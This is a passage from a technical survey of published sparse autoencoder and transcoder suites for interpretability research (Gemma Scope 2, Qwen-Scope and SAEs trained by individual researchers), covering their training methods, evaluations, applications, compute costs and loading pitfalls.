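Feature absorption, the subject of *A is for Absorption*, is a side effect of rewarding sparsity. Suppose a model represents "animal" along (1,0) and "lion" along (0,1), so its activation for the word "lion" is (1,1). An accurate SAE would use two latents for this activation. But an SAE can use just one if its lion latent points along (1,1), which includes the animal part. The animal latent then doesn't activate on lions. The reconstruction is still perfect, but anyone who uses the animal latent to detect animals will miss every lion.

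Matryoshka training counters this by adding up the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents, from a small group up to the full width, with each group containing the previous one. If the animal latent is in the small group and the lion latent is not, the small group has to reconstruct "lion" without the lion latent. Its squared error is 2 if the animal latent stays silent and 1 if it fires at strength 1. Unless the sparsity penalty outweighs that difference, the animal latent will learn to fire on lions, and the lion latent then only has to supply (0,1).

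McDougall and colleagues checked one consequence of this on the 1B base model. The earliest latents belong to the most groups, so they should be the most general and fire the most often. They did fire more often than later ones, though not in strict order. This suggests the training had the intended effect on the order of the latents, but the team did not report how much absorption remains. They also list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

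### Skip connections in transcoders

The transcoders in the first suite had done worse than SAEs at equal L0. In Gemma Scope 2 the team added a direct linear path from the MLP's input to the transcoder's output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear. For example, if an MLP added 0.2 times its input to its output on every token, an ordinary transcoder would need latents that fire all the time to imitate it. With the skip connection, the matrix W_skip can compute the linear part, so the latents only have to model the rest.

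In the team's tests, skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0 in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Google DeepMind calls them "strictly beneficial" in its announcement and recommends the versions that have them. However, whatever passes through W_skip has no latent and no label, so a researcher can measure its effect but cannot interpret it from a label.

### Crosscoders

SAEs trained on separate layers can duplicate features. If a model computes a feature at layer 10 and keeps it in the residual stream, the SAE for each later layer may have its own latent for it. Single-layer SAEs can also miss part of a feature that the model builds up over several layers, as Goodfire suspected its own SAEs did.

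A crosscoder has one set of latents for several layers. Google DeepMind trained its crosscoders on the residual stream at the four depths together. Each latent has an encoder at one of these layers and a decoder for that layer and every later one. McDougall and colleagues call this "weakly causal", because a latent cannot use information from a later layer to reconstruct an earlier layer's activations. If a latent in the 27B model has its encoder at layer 16 and large decoder columns at layers 31 and 40, the feature probably persists through the middle of the model.

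### Cross-layer transcoders and their cost

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to the MLPs. A latent at layer l reads the input to that layer's MLP and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of layer l and all later layers. In the notation of Zhuo and colleagues, without the optional skip connection:

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec^(l′→l) a^(l′), summed over all layers l′ ≤ l

Here a^(l′) holds the strengths of the latents at layer l′. The CLT needs a decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer, which makes L(L + 1)/2 matrices for L layers. The 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B need 351 matrices, and the 62 layers of the 27B model need 1,953. The matrices also get taller, because activations grow from 1,152 numbers to 5,376. With the same number of latents per layer, the 27B model's decoder matrices would be about 26 times as large in total as the 1B model's.

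Most latents are inactive on any given token, so a program can multiply only the decoder columns of the active ones. McDougall and colleagues say that this makes the computation grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. All the weights must still be in memory, so the team split them across many chips.

Gemma Scope 2 gives no explicit reason for stopping the CLTs at the 1B model, but the most likely one is the computation that larger CLTs require. For example, the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers and 32,768 latents per layer, has 666 decoder matrices and about 89 billion decoder weights, roughly eleven times as many weights as Qwen3-8B itself. The group published it and said that the computation kept them from going larger.

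It is unclear exactly how Google DeepMind trained its CLTs. In their introduction, McDougall and colleagues say the sparse multiplication made the multi-layer models practical. In an appendix, however, they write that the release contains only JumpReLU models and that they did not find it beneficial to extend the technique to JumpReLU models. They add that they typically trained multi-layer models with BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents across a whole batch, and then converted them to JumpReLU. According to the announcement, though, every model was trained with the quadratic penalty.

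Replacing batch selection with fixed thresholds can change a model. When Zhuo and colleagues did this to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of their own, the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289 and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

McDougall and colleagues saved some compute by building the multi-layer models out of finished single-layer ones. Joining the single-layer models directly produced many duplicates, since neighbouring layers often had latents for nearly the same concept. The team therefore went through the layers from earliest to latest, and each time they chose a latent they excluded the most similar ones in later layers. They then gradually lowered the target L0 over 50,000 training steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions at the end of training were still fairly similar to the initial ones. The team takes this to mean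 that the single-layer latents were a good first approximation, but it could also be because training mostly stays near its starting point. An experiment with a random start would help distinguish these explanations.

### The chat versions

The team made the chat versions by further training the base version of each SAE, transcoder and multi-layer model on conversations. These conversations paired human-written prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with replies generated by the Gemma 3 chat models.

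The chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 are trained on activations from text that the chat model would write. This corrects a weakness of the first suite, whose few chat SAEs were trained on web-style documents between chat markers. Each new chat SAE is fine-tuned from a base SAE, so latent 500 in the chat SAE started out as latent 500 in the base SAE. A researcher can compare the two to see what chat training changed, but the comparison is only a starting point because a latent's meaning may change during fine-tuning.

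In a March 2025 post, *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team had compared several ways of training chat SAEs. The methods all did about equally well, and the team recommended fine-tuning a base SAE on a small amount of chat data. The choice of fine-tuning therefore rests more on convenience than on better results. Fine-tuning also inherits the limits of the base SAE, because it has to repurpose existing latents to represent whatever is new in the chat model. Nobody has shown how often this works for rare behaviours.

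### Automatic labels

Reconstruction behaved much as in the first suite, including the higher delta loss on the residual stream.

McDougall and colleagues scored automatic labels much as Goodfire had, by having a model use each label to pick out the texts that activated the latent from a shuffled list. On the 1B base model, labels for latents that fired rarely scored slightly better than labels for those that fired often. Wider and less sparse SAEs reconstructed activations better, but their label scores did not differ significantly.

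An average score of this kind can mislead, as Smith and colleagues pointed out, because it gives every latent the same weight however often it fires. Suppose an SAE has 99 latents that each fire once in 10,000 tokens and score 0.9, and one that fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90. Weighted by how often each latent fires, the average is 0.51, which is closer to what a researcher would find when reading the active latents on a typical token. The frequency penalty reduces this problem in Gemma Scope 2 because it keeps any latent from dominating to that extent.

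Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether the labels hold in other languages, which the team had not done. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets through Gemma 3 27B. He then selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia label described a topic or meaning.

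If such a label is right, the latent should fire on the Serbian translation too. The latents failed to fire on the Serbian sentences up to four times as often as on English rewordings. They failed up to 1.35 times as often on the Cyrillic version as on the Latin one, although the two differ only in script. The gap between Serbian and English grew in deeper layers.

Karne acknowledges that the factor of four is an upper bound, because he chose latents that had already fired on the English and Russian sentences. The comparison between the two alphabets does not have this problem. He also used the sparse SAEs, with 10 to 20 active latents per token, so a latent could fail to fire on a sentence because its activation fell just short of the threshold. Even so, the result fits the first suite's high delta loss on the multilingual European Parliament texts. A researcher monitoring Gemma 3 with a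 latent labelled "deception" should test it in each language the monitor has to cover.

### Attribution graphs

Transcoders let researchers draw an attribution graph for a single prediction. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the latents that fired and the predicted token, and the edges show how strongly one node contributes to another. Whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct in the MLP outputs appears as error nodes, which researchers can't interpret. Researchers then prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the prediction.

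McDougall and colleagues generally found that CLTs give simpler graphs than single-layer transcoders, with fewer nodes and edges. Their published plot covers only one prompt on the 1B chat model, "The National Data Authority (N", and shows how many latents it takes to account for a given share of the influence on the prediction. CLTs needed fewer than single-layer transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number for both. This agrees with earlier work at Anthropic. The comparison was possible only on the two smallest models, and users have to trace circuits in the 4B, 12B and 27B models with the single-layer transcoders.

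Some latents in those transcoders closely match a single MLP neuron in both their encoder and decoder directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a search for such latents in 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they made up 5.9% of the latents for the 1B model and 37.1% for the 27B model. They also fired far more often than the others, so they accounted for 57.9% of all latent activity in the 1B model and 82.8% in the 27B model.

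For much of what a graph shows in the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, a researcher could have looked at the model's own neurons, but the transcoders still had advantages. At the usual sparsity of 10 to 100 latents per token, Gemma Scope transcoders passed more of the influence from prompt to prediction through interpretable nodes than the strongest neurons did. They were also much better at detecting specific two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder latent actually responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best-matching neuron in almost none. However, the latents that did not match a neuron varied more between training runs, so it would be sensible to look for such a latent in the suite's repeated seeds before building an argument on it.

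### Which one to use

For steering or for finding latents tied to a behaviour, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs at the four depths, with a width of 262K and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. The model card gives 65K as an alternative width. For tracing circuits, it recommends the every-layer transcoders with skip connections, with a width of 16K if the graphs would take too much compute at 262K.

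The every-layer SAEs come only with target L0s of 10 and 100, so the medium setting exists at just four layers. A researcher who finds something interesting at layer 20 of the 27B model has to choose between the L0-10 SAE, which may leave out weaker latents, and the L0-100 SAE, which has far more latents to read, or move to layer 16 or 31.

Google DeepMind's Hugging Face landing page, *Gemma Scope 2*, links to ten repositories, one for each model, under the same CC-BY-4.0 licence as the first suite. It also links to Mishax, the internal tool the team used to access Gemma 3's activations. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a demo built around safety-relevant latents in the 27B chat model, which people can use without running anything themselves.

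### A release after the research had slowed

The team that made the suite had stopped treating SAEs as a research priority before releasing it. Smith and colleagues explained the change in March 2025, after SAEs did poorly on practical tasks. In the December announcement, the team repeated that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" and said it hoped the suite would still be useful to others.

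A research team can decide that designing new SAEs is a poor use of its time without concluding that existing ones are useless, and a company that has already built the training code can produce a large suite far more easily than outsiders can. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited about new architectures and more interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange model behaviour. Their list of open problems also invites researchers to find tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

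## Qwen-Scope and the autoencoders trained by single researchers

In April 2026, four months after Gemma Scope 2, Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, which covers every layer of seven of its Qwen models. Alibaba trained it on far fewer tokens than Google used for the first Gemma Scope. By then, individual researchers were also publishing SAEs, usually for one to three layers of models the suites did not cover.

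### What Alibaba released

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs, two for each model. Each group has one SAE per layer, on the residual stream.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per activation | Width and L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base | 28 | 2,048 | 32K at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 36 | 4,096 | 64K at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B base | 24 | 2,048 | 32K at 50 and 100 |
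| Qwen3.5-9B base | 32 | 4,096 | 64K at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B chat | 64 | 5,120 | 80K at 50 and 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base | 48 | 2,048 | 32K at 50, 128K at 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base | 40 | 2,048 | 32K at 50, 128K at 100 |

The groups add up to 544 SAEs. All use TopK, so the L0 is fixed in advance. The suite has no transcoders and no SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, so a researcher can follow a concept from layer to layer but cannot trace the computation that changes it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* presents another suite, for the chat versions of smaller Qwen3 models, that includes SAEs on attention and MLP outputs as well. It was trained on a public dataset, FineWeb-Edu, while Alibaba's training text is private.

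The terms are also stricter than those of the other suites. Deng and colleagues forbid using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities outside scientific research, or to produce content that violates "socialist core values". Violators lose their authorisation automatically. A tester who steers a Qwen model towards violent text to check a filter would need to be sure that this counts as research.

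### Half a billion tokens

Alibaba Cloud reports training on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from each model's own pretraining text, compared with Google's 4 to 16 billion per SAE. To keep latents active, Deng and colleagues added the extra loss term from OpenAI's TopK work, and report a negligible number of dead latents in almost all the SAEs. They also discarded activations with extreme norms, which occurred mostly at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Anyone using the SAEs for those two models should skip the same tokens.

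The technical report gives no FVU, delta loss or label scores, so it doesn't show how good the SAEs are at this budget. A later experiment gives an indirect answer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs of the same width as Alibaba's on Qwen3-8B, trained on different amounts of randomly chosen text. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at one sparsity setting, all on scales where higher is better:

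| Training tokens | L0 | Loss recovered | Absence of absorption | Label score | Probe on one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 85.6 | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.852 | 0.703 |
| 25 million | 86.1 | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.867 | 0.692 |
| 50 million | 85.8 | 0.986 | 0.944 | 0.867 | 0.692 |
| 500 million | 87.2 | 0.989 | 0.880 | 0.866 | 0.669 |

A hundred times more data cut the unrecovered loss from 1.6% to 1.1%. Label scores stopped improving at 25 million tokens, and feature absorption got worse with more data, possibly because specialised latents have time to form and take over from general ones in a longer run. By these measures, half a billion tokens is enough training data.

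However, according to the study's subtitle, functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility". SAEs can score alike and still contain different latents. Averages also hide rare concepts. A latent that should fire once in ten million tokens gets about 50 examples in Alibaba's data and 800 in a Google run of eight billion tokens. Studies that need a large suite are often looking for such rare latents.

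Alibaba did not publish the usual figures for Qwen-Scope, which would have settled much of this. *REINS SAE*, a much smaller release for two Qwen3.5 base models, lists a normalised reconstruction error of 11.0% for the 4B model and 9.5% for the 2B, with under 1% of latents dead and about 128 active per token.

### What a mixture-of-experts model changes

The last two models in Alibaba's list are mixture-of-experts models. Each of their layers has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router that selects a few experts for each token based on its activation. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token.

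The chosen experts add their output to the residual stream just as a single MLP would, so an SAE placed there needs no new design. Its size depends on the length of the activation, which is 2,048 numbers in both this model and Qwen3-1.7B, so a 32K SAE has 134 million weights for either. Alibaba's SAEs for the 27B model, which is dense (it uses every parameter for every token), have 839 million each. The whole mixture-of-experts model still has to be in memory, though, as with DeepSeek-R1.

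A short activation in a large model may have to hold more concepts, and Deng and colleagues trained the 128K SAEs, which are 64 times as wide as the activation, to capture finer structure. They did not report whether the wider SAEs captured it. This will be hard for users to test because the narrow SAEs come only with an L0 of 50 and the wide ones only with an L0 of 100, so any difference between them could be due to width or L0.

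Transcoders would be harder, because an ordinary transcoder imitates one fixed function, and in a mixture-of-experts model the function depends on which experts the router picks. If one expert doubles its input and another reverses its sign, two nearly identical activations on either side of the router's boundary get outputs pointing in opposite directions. The transcoder then has to learn the boundary as well as both experts.

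Steering can cross that boundary by accident. Suppose a router picks expert A when the first number in the activation is larger and expert B when the second is. The activation (3,4) goes to B, but adding (2,0) to strengthen some concept gives (5,4), which goes to A. The token then gets a different computation for reasons that may have little to do with the concept. Alibaba steered the 30B model successfully in one experiment, described below, but did not measure how often the choice of experts changed.

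### Steering and comparing benchmarks

Deng and colleagues built several applications on the suite to show that SAEs can help develop models as well as explain them. All the results come from the developer.

The steering evidence consists of two examples. In the first, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by strength, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it. The reply then stayed in English. In the second, they raised a latent for classical Chinese while the model continued a modern story, and the style changed. The team reports no success rate over many prompts and doesn't compare the method with a steering vector or with asking for classical Chinese in the prompt.

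The work on benchmarks is more original. Developers test models on dozens of question sets, and many questions are near copies of one another. The team wanted to find such redundancy without testing any models. They recorded which latents fire on the last token of each question and calculated:

redundancy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

Here N is the number of questions, F is the number of different latents the whole benchmark activates, and c_n is the average share of those latents that n randomly chosen questions together activate. If three questions activate latents {1,2}, {1,2} and {1,3}, then F is 3, c_1, c_2 and c_3 are 2/3, 8/9 and 1, and redundancy is about 0.85. If they instead activate {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, then F is 6, the shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and redundancy is 0.33.

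To check the latent-based measure, the team tested how well random subsets of each benchmark reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of 26 pretraining checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, this direct measure and the latent-based one had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

Part of that agreement could come from size, since larger benchmarks tend to be more redundant on both measures. The team gives two counterexamples: GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, is more redundant than a general-knowledge set of 3,000, and a set of 26,529 graduate-level questions has relatively low redundancy. They did not try a method that needs less computation, such as counting distinct words or comparing text embeddings, so it is unclear how much the SAE contributes.

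The same method measures the overlap between two benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K does, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Deng and colleagues conclude from this that a test suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K. The overlap is too small to justify that conclusion, because MATH doesn't activate over a third of GSM8K's latents. Across the 28 possible pairs of eight benchmarks, overlap correlated at 0.68 with how similarly the benchmarks scored the models, and at 0.76 after the team removed the effect of general ability. Overlap can therefore help identify which benchmarks to compare more closely.

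### Classifying toxic text and writing safety data

For the toxicity test, the team used about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic. In each language, they used 4,000 texts to choose latents and 1,000 for testing. They scored each latent by the share of toxic texts on which it fired at least once, minus the share of clean texts on which it did. The classifier called a text toxic if any of the one, two, five or ten highest-scoring latents fired.

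In English, the classifier reached an F1 above 0.90 on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches. On this balanced test, flagging everything would score 0.67. Using more latents helped little. One likely reason is that false alarms add up: if ten latents each fire independently on 2% of clean texts, the classifier flags 18% of them.

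Latents chosen on English text worked well in Russian and French but much worse in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The Qwen team reports that a tenth of the labelled examples gave 99% of the performance, and gives this as the reason to use latents instead of training a classifier. But the team trained no classifier for comparison, and a linear probe on the same 4,000 texts would take almost no compute. The 0.90 is also slightly inflated because it comes from the layer that did best on the test set, although the layer with the best latent in the selection data usually did about as well.

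The team also used latents to decide what safety training data to write. They looked for safety-related latents at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B that existing examples never activated, had a language model write prompts from the labels, and kept only prompts on which the latent fired. They then fine-tuned the model on general instructions plus various safety data:

| Safety data | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Accuracy |
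|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 ordinary synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 chosen by latent | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

This experiment uses the right baseline, synthetic data written without the SAE, and training on latent-chosen data gives accuracy almost six points higher. All of the gain comes from harmless requests. The model trained on latent-chosen data complied with slightly more harmful requests than either model trained on the other 8,000-example mixes. The overall accuracy doesn't show this tradeoff, which may be a good one for a developer who wants fewer needless refusals.

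Alibaba Cloud advertises a 15-fold gain in data efficiency, which presumably compares the 8,000 examples with the 120,000. Scores did not rise steadily with more examples, though. The score with 40,000 real examples was 70.25%, lower than the score with 8,000.

### Using latents during training

The last experiments changed the models' weights. Multilingual models occasionally slip into the wrong language. The Qwen team found that the Chinese latent's score, before TopK is applied, rises over the tokens leading up to a slip into Chinese. To ordinary fine-tuning, they added a penalty equal to the amount by which that score exceeds its average for the language of the text. If the Chinese latent averages −2 on English text and reaches 1 on some token, the penalty for that token is 3.

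The table gives the share of replies with unwanted text in each language after training on 210,000 examples. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | With GRPO | With another penalty | With SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.12% | 0.07% |
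| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.07% |

The method clearly outperforms the alternatives on the small model, but on the 8B model it does so only for Korean. For Chinese, the most common slip, it is barely ahead of methods that need no SAE. Deng and colleagues write that general ability holds up, yet the 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 52.2% to 50.1%, compared with a drop of about 1.3 points for the two rival methods.

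To reduce endless repetition, the team turned up the latents that rise when a model gets stuck in a loop. This produced one looping reply in each group of attempts during reinforcement learning, which gave the model a bad example to learn from. The team avoided penalising these latents because they also fire when a user asks the model to repeat a question, so a penalty could damage a normal ability. Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning on all three models tested, including the 30B mixture-of-experts model. Instruction following got worse on all three, and on the two larger ones it ended up below the result of ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment also lacks an obvious control, which would use looping replies made by copying a sentence many times.

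Before this, the team had tried to steer the model towards better answers during reinforcement learning, but steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and made the text less fluent. This is one of the few negative results in the paper, and it agrees with Goodfire's pirate experiment, in which stronger steering made the model get facts wrong.

### SAEs by single researchers

David Chanin has five releases on Neuronpedia's list. For one of them, his team used leftover computing time from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, to train Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B at essentially every layer. In *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, they report training on 750 million tokens with a width of 32K and say they hardly tuned the settings.

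At layer 12 of the 2B model, their standard SAE explains 73% of the variance with 40 latents per token. The pruning study measured the same share for an official Gemma Scope SAE with 89 latents per token. The two measurements used different texts and possibly different layers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but their SAE was evidently not far behind Gemma Scope's.

The newer SAEs by Chanin and others cover far fewer layers:

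| Trained by | Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Chanin | Gemma 4 E2B | 17 | 65K |
| David Chanin | Gemma 4 E4B | 7, 21, 35 | 65K |
| David Chanin | Gemma 4 31B | 30 | 131K |
| David Chanin | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 11 | 65K |
| David Chanin | Olmo 3 7B | 4, 16 and others | 65K |
| Bartosz Cywinski | Olmo 3 32B | 32 | 131K |
| Adam Karvonen | Qwen3 32B | 32 | 65K |
| Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | 3, 7, 11, 15, 23 and possibly others | 131K |

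The Olmo models come from the Allen Institute for AI, and gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Neuronpedia added Arditi's SAEs in September 2025 and Karvonen's and Cywinski's in May 2026. All of these SAEs take residual stream activations as input.

It is often unclear how much data these autoencoders were trained on. Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1125-32B* page names Cywinski's SAE, but the site has no training configuration for it or for Arditi's. Another researcher's SAE for Qwen3-8B, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, gives an indirect clue about Karvonen's. It was trained on about 100 million tokens with a "Karvonen-matched recipe" and explains roughly 80% of the variance.

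The labels should be read with the same caution as those for the large suites. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one of Arditi's layer 11 latents the label "the", while GPT-5 described the same latent as marking the start of a text.

Tawfeek (2026) repaired Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 E4B and reports in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* that Chanin trained them on the base model, with a billion tokens and 100 active latents. They were useless on the chat model, where explained variance was −1,008 at layer 7, −268 at layer 21 and −69 at layer 35. At layer 7, the error was about a thousand times that of always predicting the average. Google's base SAEs for Gemma 2 had worked quite well on the chat model, so researchers can't assume that SAEs will transfer as well in the next generation of a model family.

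Tawfeek continued training from Chanin's weights on chat-model activations, for about 25 million tokens per layer, and raised explained variance to between 0.81 and 0.87. He also found that on long texts, 0.1% of the tokens accounted for 56% to 88% of the original SAEs' error on the base model. The activations for those tokens had ordinary norms, so the usual outlier filter, which Alibaba also used, would have missed them.

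### What one SAE costs

Few of these researchers report how much computing their training took. *qwen3 0.6b SAE* describes training one SAE for each layer of a very small model in about three hours on a single rented RTX 6000 Ada graphics card, though a restart spoiled layer 17. *SONAR SAEs* (Pochinkov and Darmawan, 2025) reports about 32 hours on one Nvidia A100 for an SAE with a width of 131K and 1.2 billion training tokens. That SAE reads sentence embeddings instead of a language model's layers, but the training work is the same kind.

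That work grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, which allows an estimate for the others:

| SAE | Weights | Tokens | Estimated A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and Darmawan | 268 million | 1.23 billion | 32 (reported) |
| Chanin, one layer of Gemma 4 E4B | 336 million | 1 billion | 33 |
| Qwen-Scope, one layer of Qwen3.5-27B | 839 million | 0.5 billion | 41 |
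| Qwen-Scope, all 128 SAEs for that model | 107 billion | 0.5 billion | 5,200 |

These estimates could be off by a factor of several. Google's chips did about four times as much of this work per hour when the company trained Gemma Scope. Still, a person with a modest grant could afford to train one SAE, while a full set for one 27B model costs a hundred times as much.

The table leaves out the compute needed to run the language model and collect activations. Including it narrows the gap between a single SAE and the full set, because one pass over the text yields the activations of every layer. If that pass took 100 hours for the 27B model, a single SAE would take 141 hours and the full set 5,300, a ratio of 38 instead of 128. A researcher training an SAE on one layer needs the whole pass, but could train another on the next layer in only 41 more hours if there is room to store the activations.

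Training a suite takes less compute if its makers accept narrower SAEs and less training data. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a 27B model with one SAE each, half as wide as Alibaba's and trained on 110 million tokens of code. By the same estimate, this took under 300 A100 hours. The later training on code made the SAEs worse on the model's reasoning text, where the checkpoints saved at 50 million tokens did better than the final ones. Light of Baldr's *gemma4 sae dataset*, which covers all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, reports only "significant compute".

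Repairs are cheaper still. Tawfeek's 25 million tokens per layer are a fortieth of Chanin's billion, or about an hour on the same card.

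## What the releases save an independent researcher

Most people who want to study a model with an SAE download one that somebody else paid to train. How much this saves them depends on what they would have done without it.

### One SAE, trained or downloaded

A researcher could use Google DeepMind's method to train an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, halfway through the model. This would require activations for eight billion tokens, which take up about 104 TiB at 3,584 four-byte numbers per token. The finished SAE has about 940 million weights and takes up 3.8 gigabytes. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the SAE would download in five minutes and the activations in three and a half months.

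The releases also save computing time. At the speed Pochinkov and Darmawan reported for their SAE, training this one would take an A100 graphics card about 730 hours, or a month. The researcher would also have to run the first 21 layers of Gemma 2 9B on all eight billion tokens, which takes roughly 8 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 5.6 billion to train the SAE on it. Anyone unsure which sparsity they need would have to train several SAEs, whereas Gemma Scope already offers several for each location.

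An individual would be unlikely to copy Google, though. They could avoid the storage by generating activations as needed, and they could use far less text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, label scores for SAEs on Qwen3-8B stopped improving after 25 million tokens. If Gemma 2 behaves similarly, a run of 50 million tokens would produce a usable SAE:

| | Google's method | Short run | Download |
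|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 50 million | already spent |
| Activations, if stored | 104 TiB | 0.65 TiB | none |
| SAE training on one A100 | about 730 hours | about 5 hours | none |
| Examples seen of a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens | 800 | 5 | 800 |

Downloading one SAE saves between an afternoon and a month of computing. An SAE trained in an afternoon would probably miss many rare concepts, and no other researcher would have results on its latents. The saving is larger for studies that need many layers, because the researcher would otherwise have to train an SAE for each one.

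### What the user still pays for

The researcher still has to run the language model, and a released SAE does not reduce the memory this takes. Gemma 2 9B takes about 18 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and the SAE adds another 2, so both fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Llama 3.3 70B takes about 140 gigabytes before any SAE is loaded.

The latents also need labels. If a language model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each label, labelling all 131,072 latents of one SAE means reading 262 million tokens, and Gemma Scope has hundreds of SAEs to label. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, sought a separate grant for this work, according to Manifund's *decode research compute for generating dashboards*. The group had by then produced about 20% of the pages for Gemma Scope's latents and described the task as compute-heavy.

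Labels also go out of date. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, an update from November 2025, lists the Gemma Scope SAEs that got new labels from a method designed for newer reasoning models. For the 9B base model, these were at layers 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32, so the layer 20 SAE in the example above kept its older labels. The chat model's SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 also got new labels.

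With any release, the researcher still has to test the latents. A label suggests what a latent responds to, but the researcher has to check this on relevant text, compare the latent with random ones, and measure the effect of changing it. Most of the work in the studies below went into these steps.

### Loading an SAE

The weights for nearly all these releases are on Hugging Face, but in different formats. SAELens, a free Python library, handles many of those differences. According to Decode Research's *SAELens*, a user can load an SAE in one call by giving the names of the release and the SAE. The library also has functions that convert activations to latent strengths and back. These accept activations from any PyTorch model, so researchers can keep using their existing tools to run the model.

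SAELens can also train SAEs, and anything trained with it loads directly from Hugging Face. This helps single researchers reach other users. For instance, dams2005's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* packages SAEs for a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI in the SAELens format. A volunteer has to write a custom loader for SAEs made with other software.

A loader can also be wrong without raising an error. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* (2026), a study of SAE-based safety controls, used Llama Scope at layer 15 and found that SAELens 6.44.2 did not automatically apply the suite's thresholds or activation scaling. The researchers wrote this step themselves, rescaling the activations to an average length of 64 (the square root of 4,096), excluding the unusually large first token from that average, and applying a threshold of 0.3555.

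If a researcher leaves out the threshold, latents with small positive scores count as active, and the SAE looks much less sparse than it is. Wrong scaling would make even a correct threshold switch off the wrong latents. The Llama Scope paper describes building the scaling into the weights, but the 2026 study found that the files don't match this description, so the documentation alone is not reliable. Measuring L0 and reconstruction error on a few hundred texts takes minutes and would probably reveal either mistake.

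Several free notebooks teach how to use these tools. The SAELens tutorials cover loading and analysing a published SAE, training a new one, and finding which output words a latent promotes. Google DeepMind provides notebooks for both Gemma Scope suites. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, built exercises on the 2024 suite, and Google DeepMind expected ARENA to move them to Gemma Scope 2.

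### Neuronpedia

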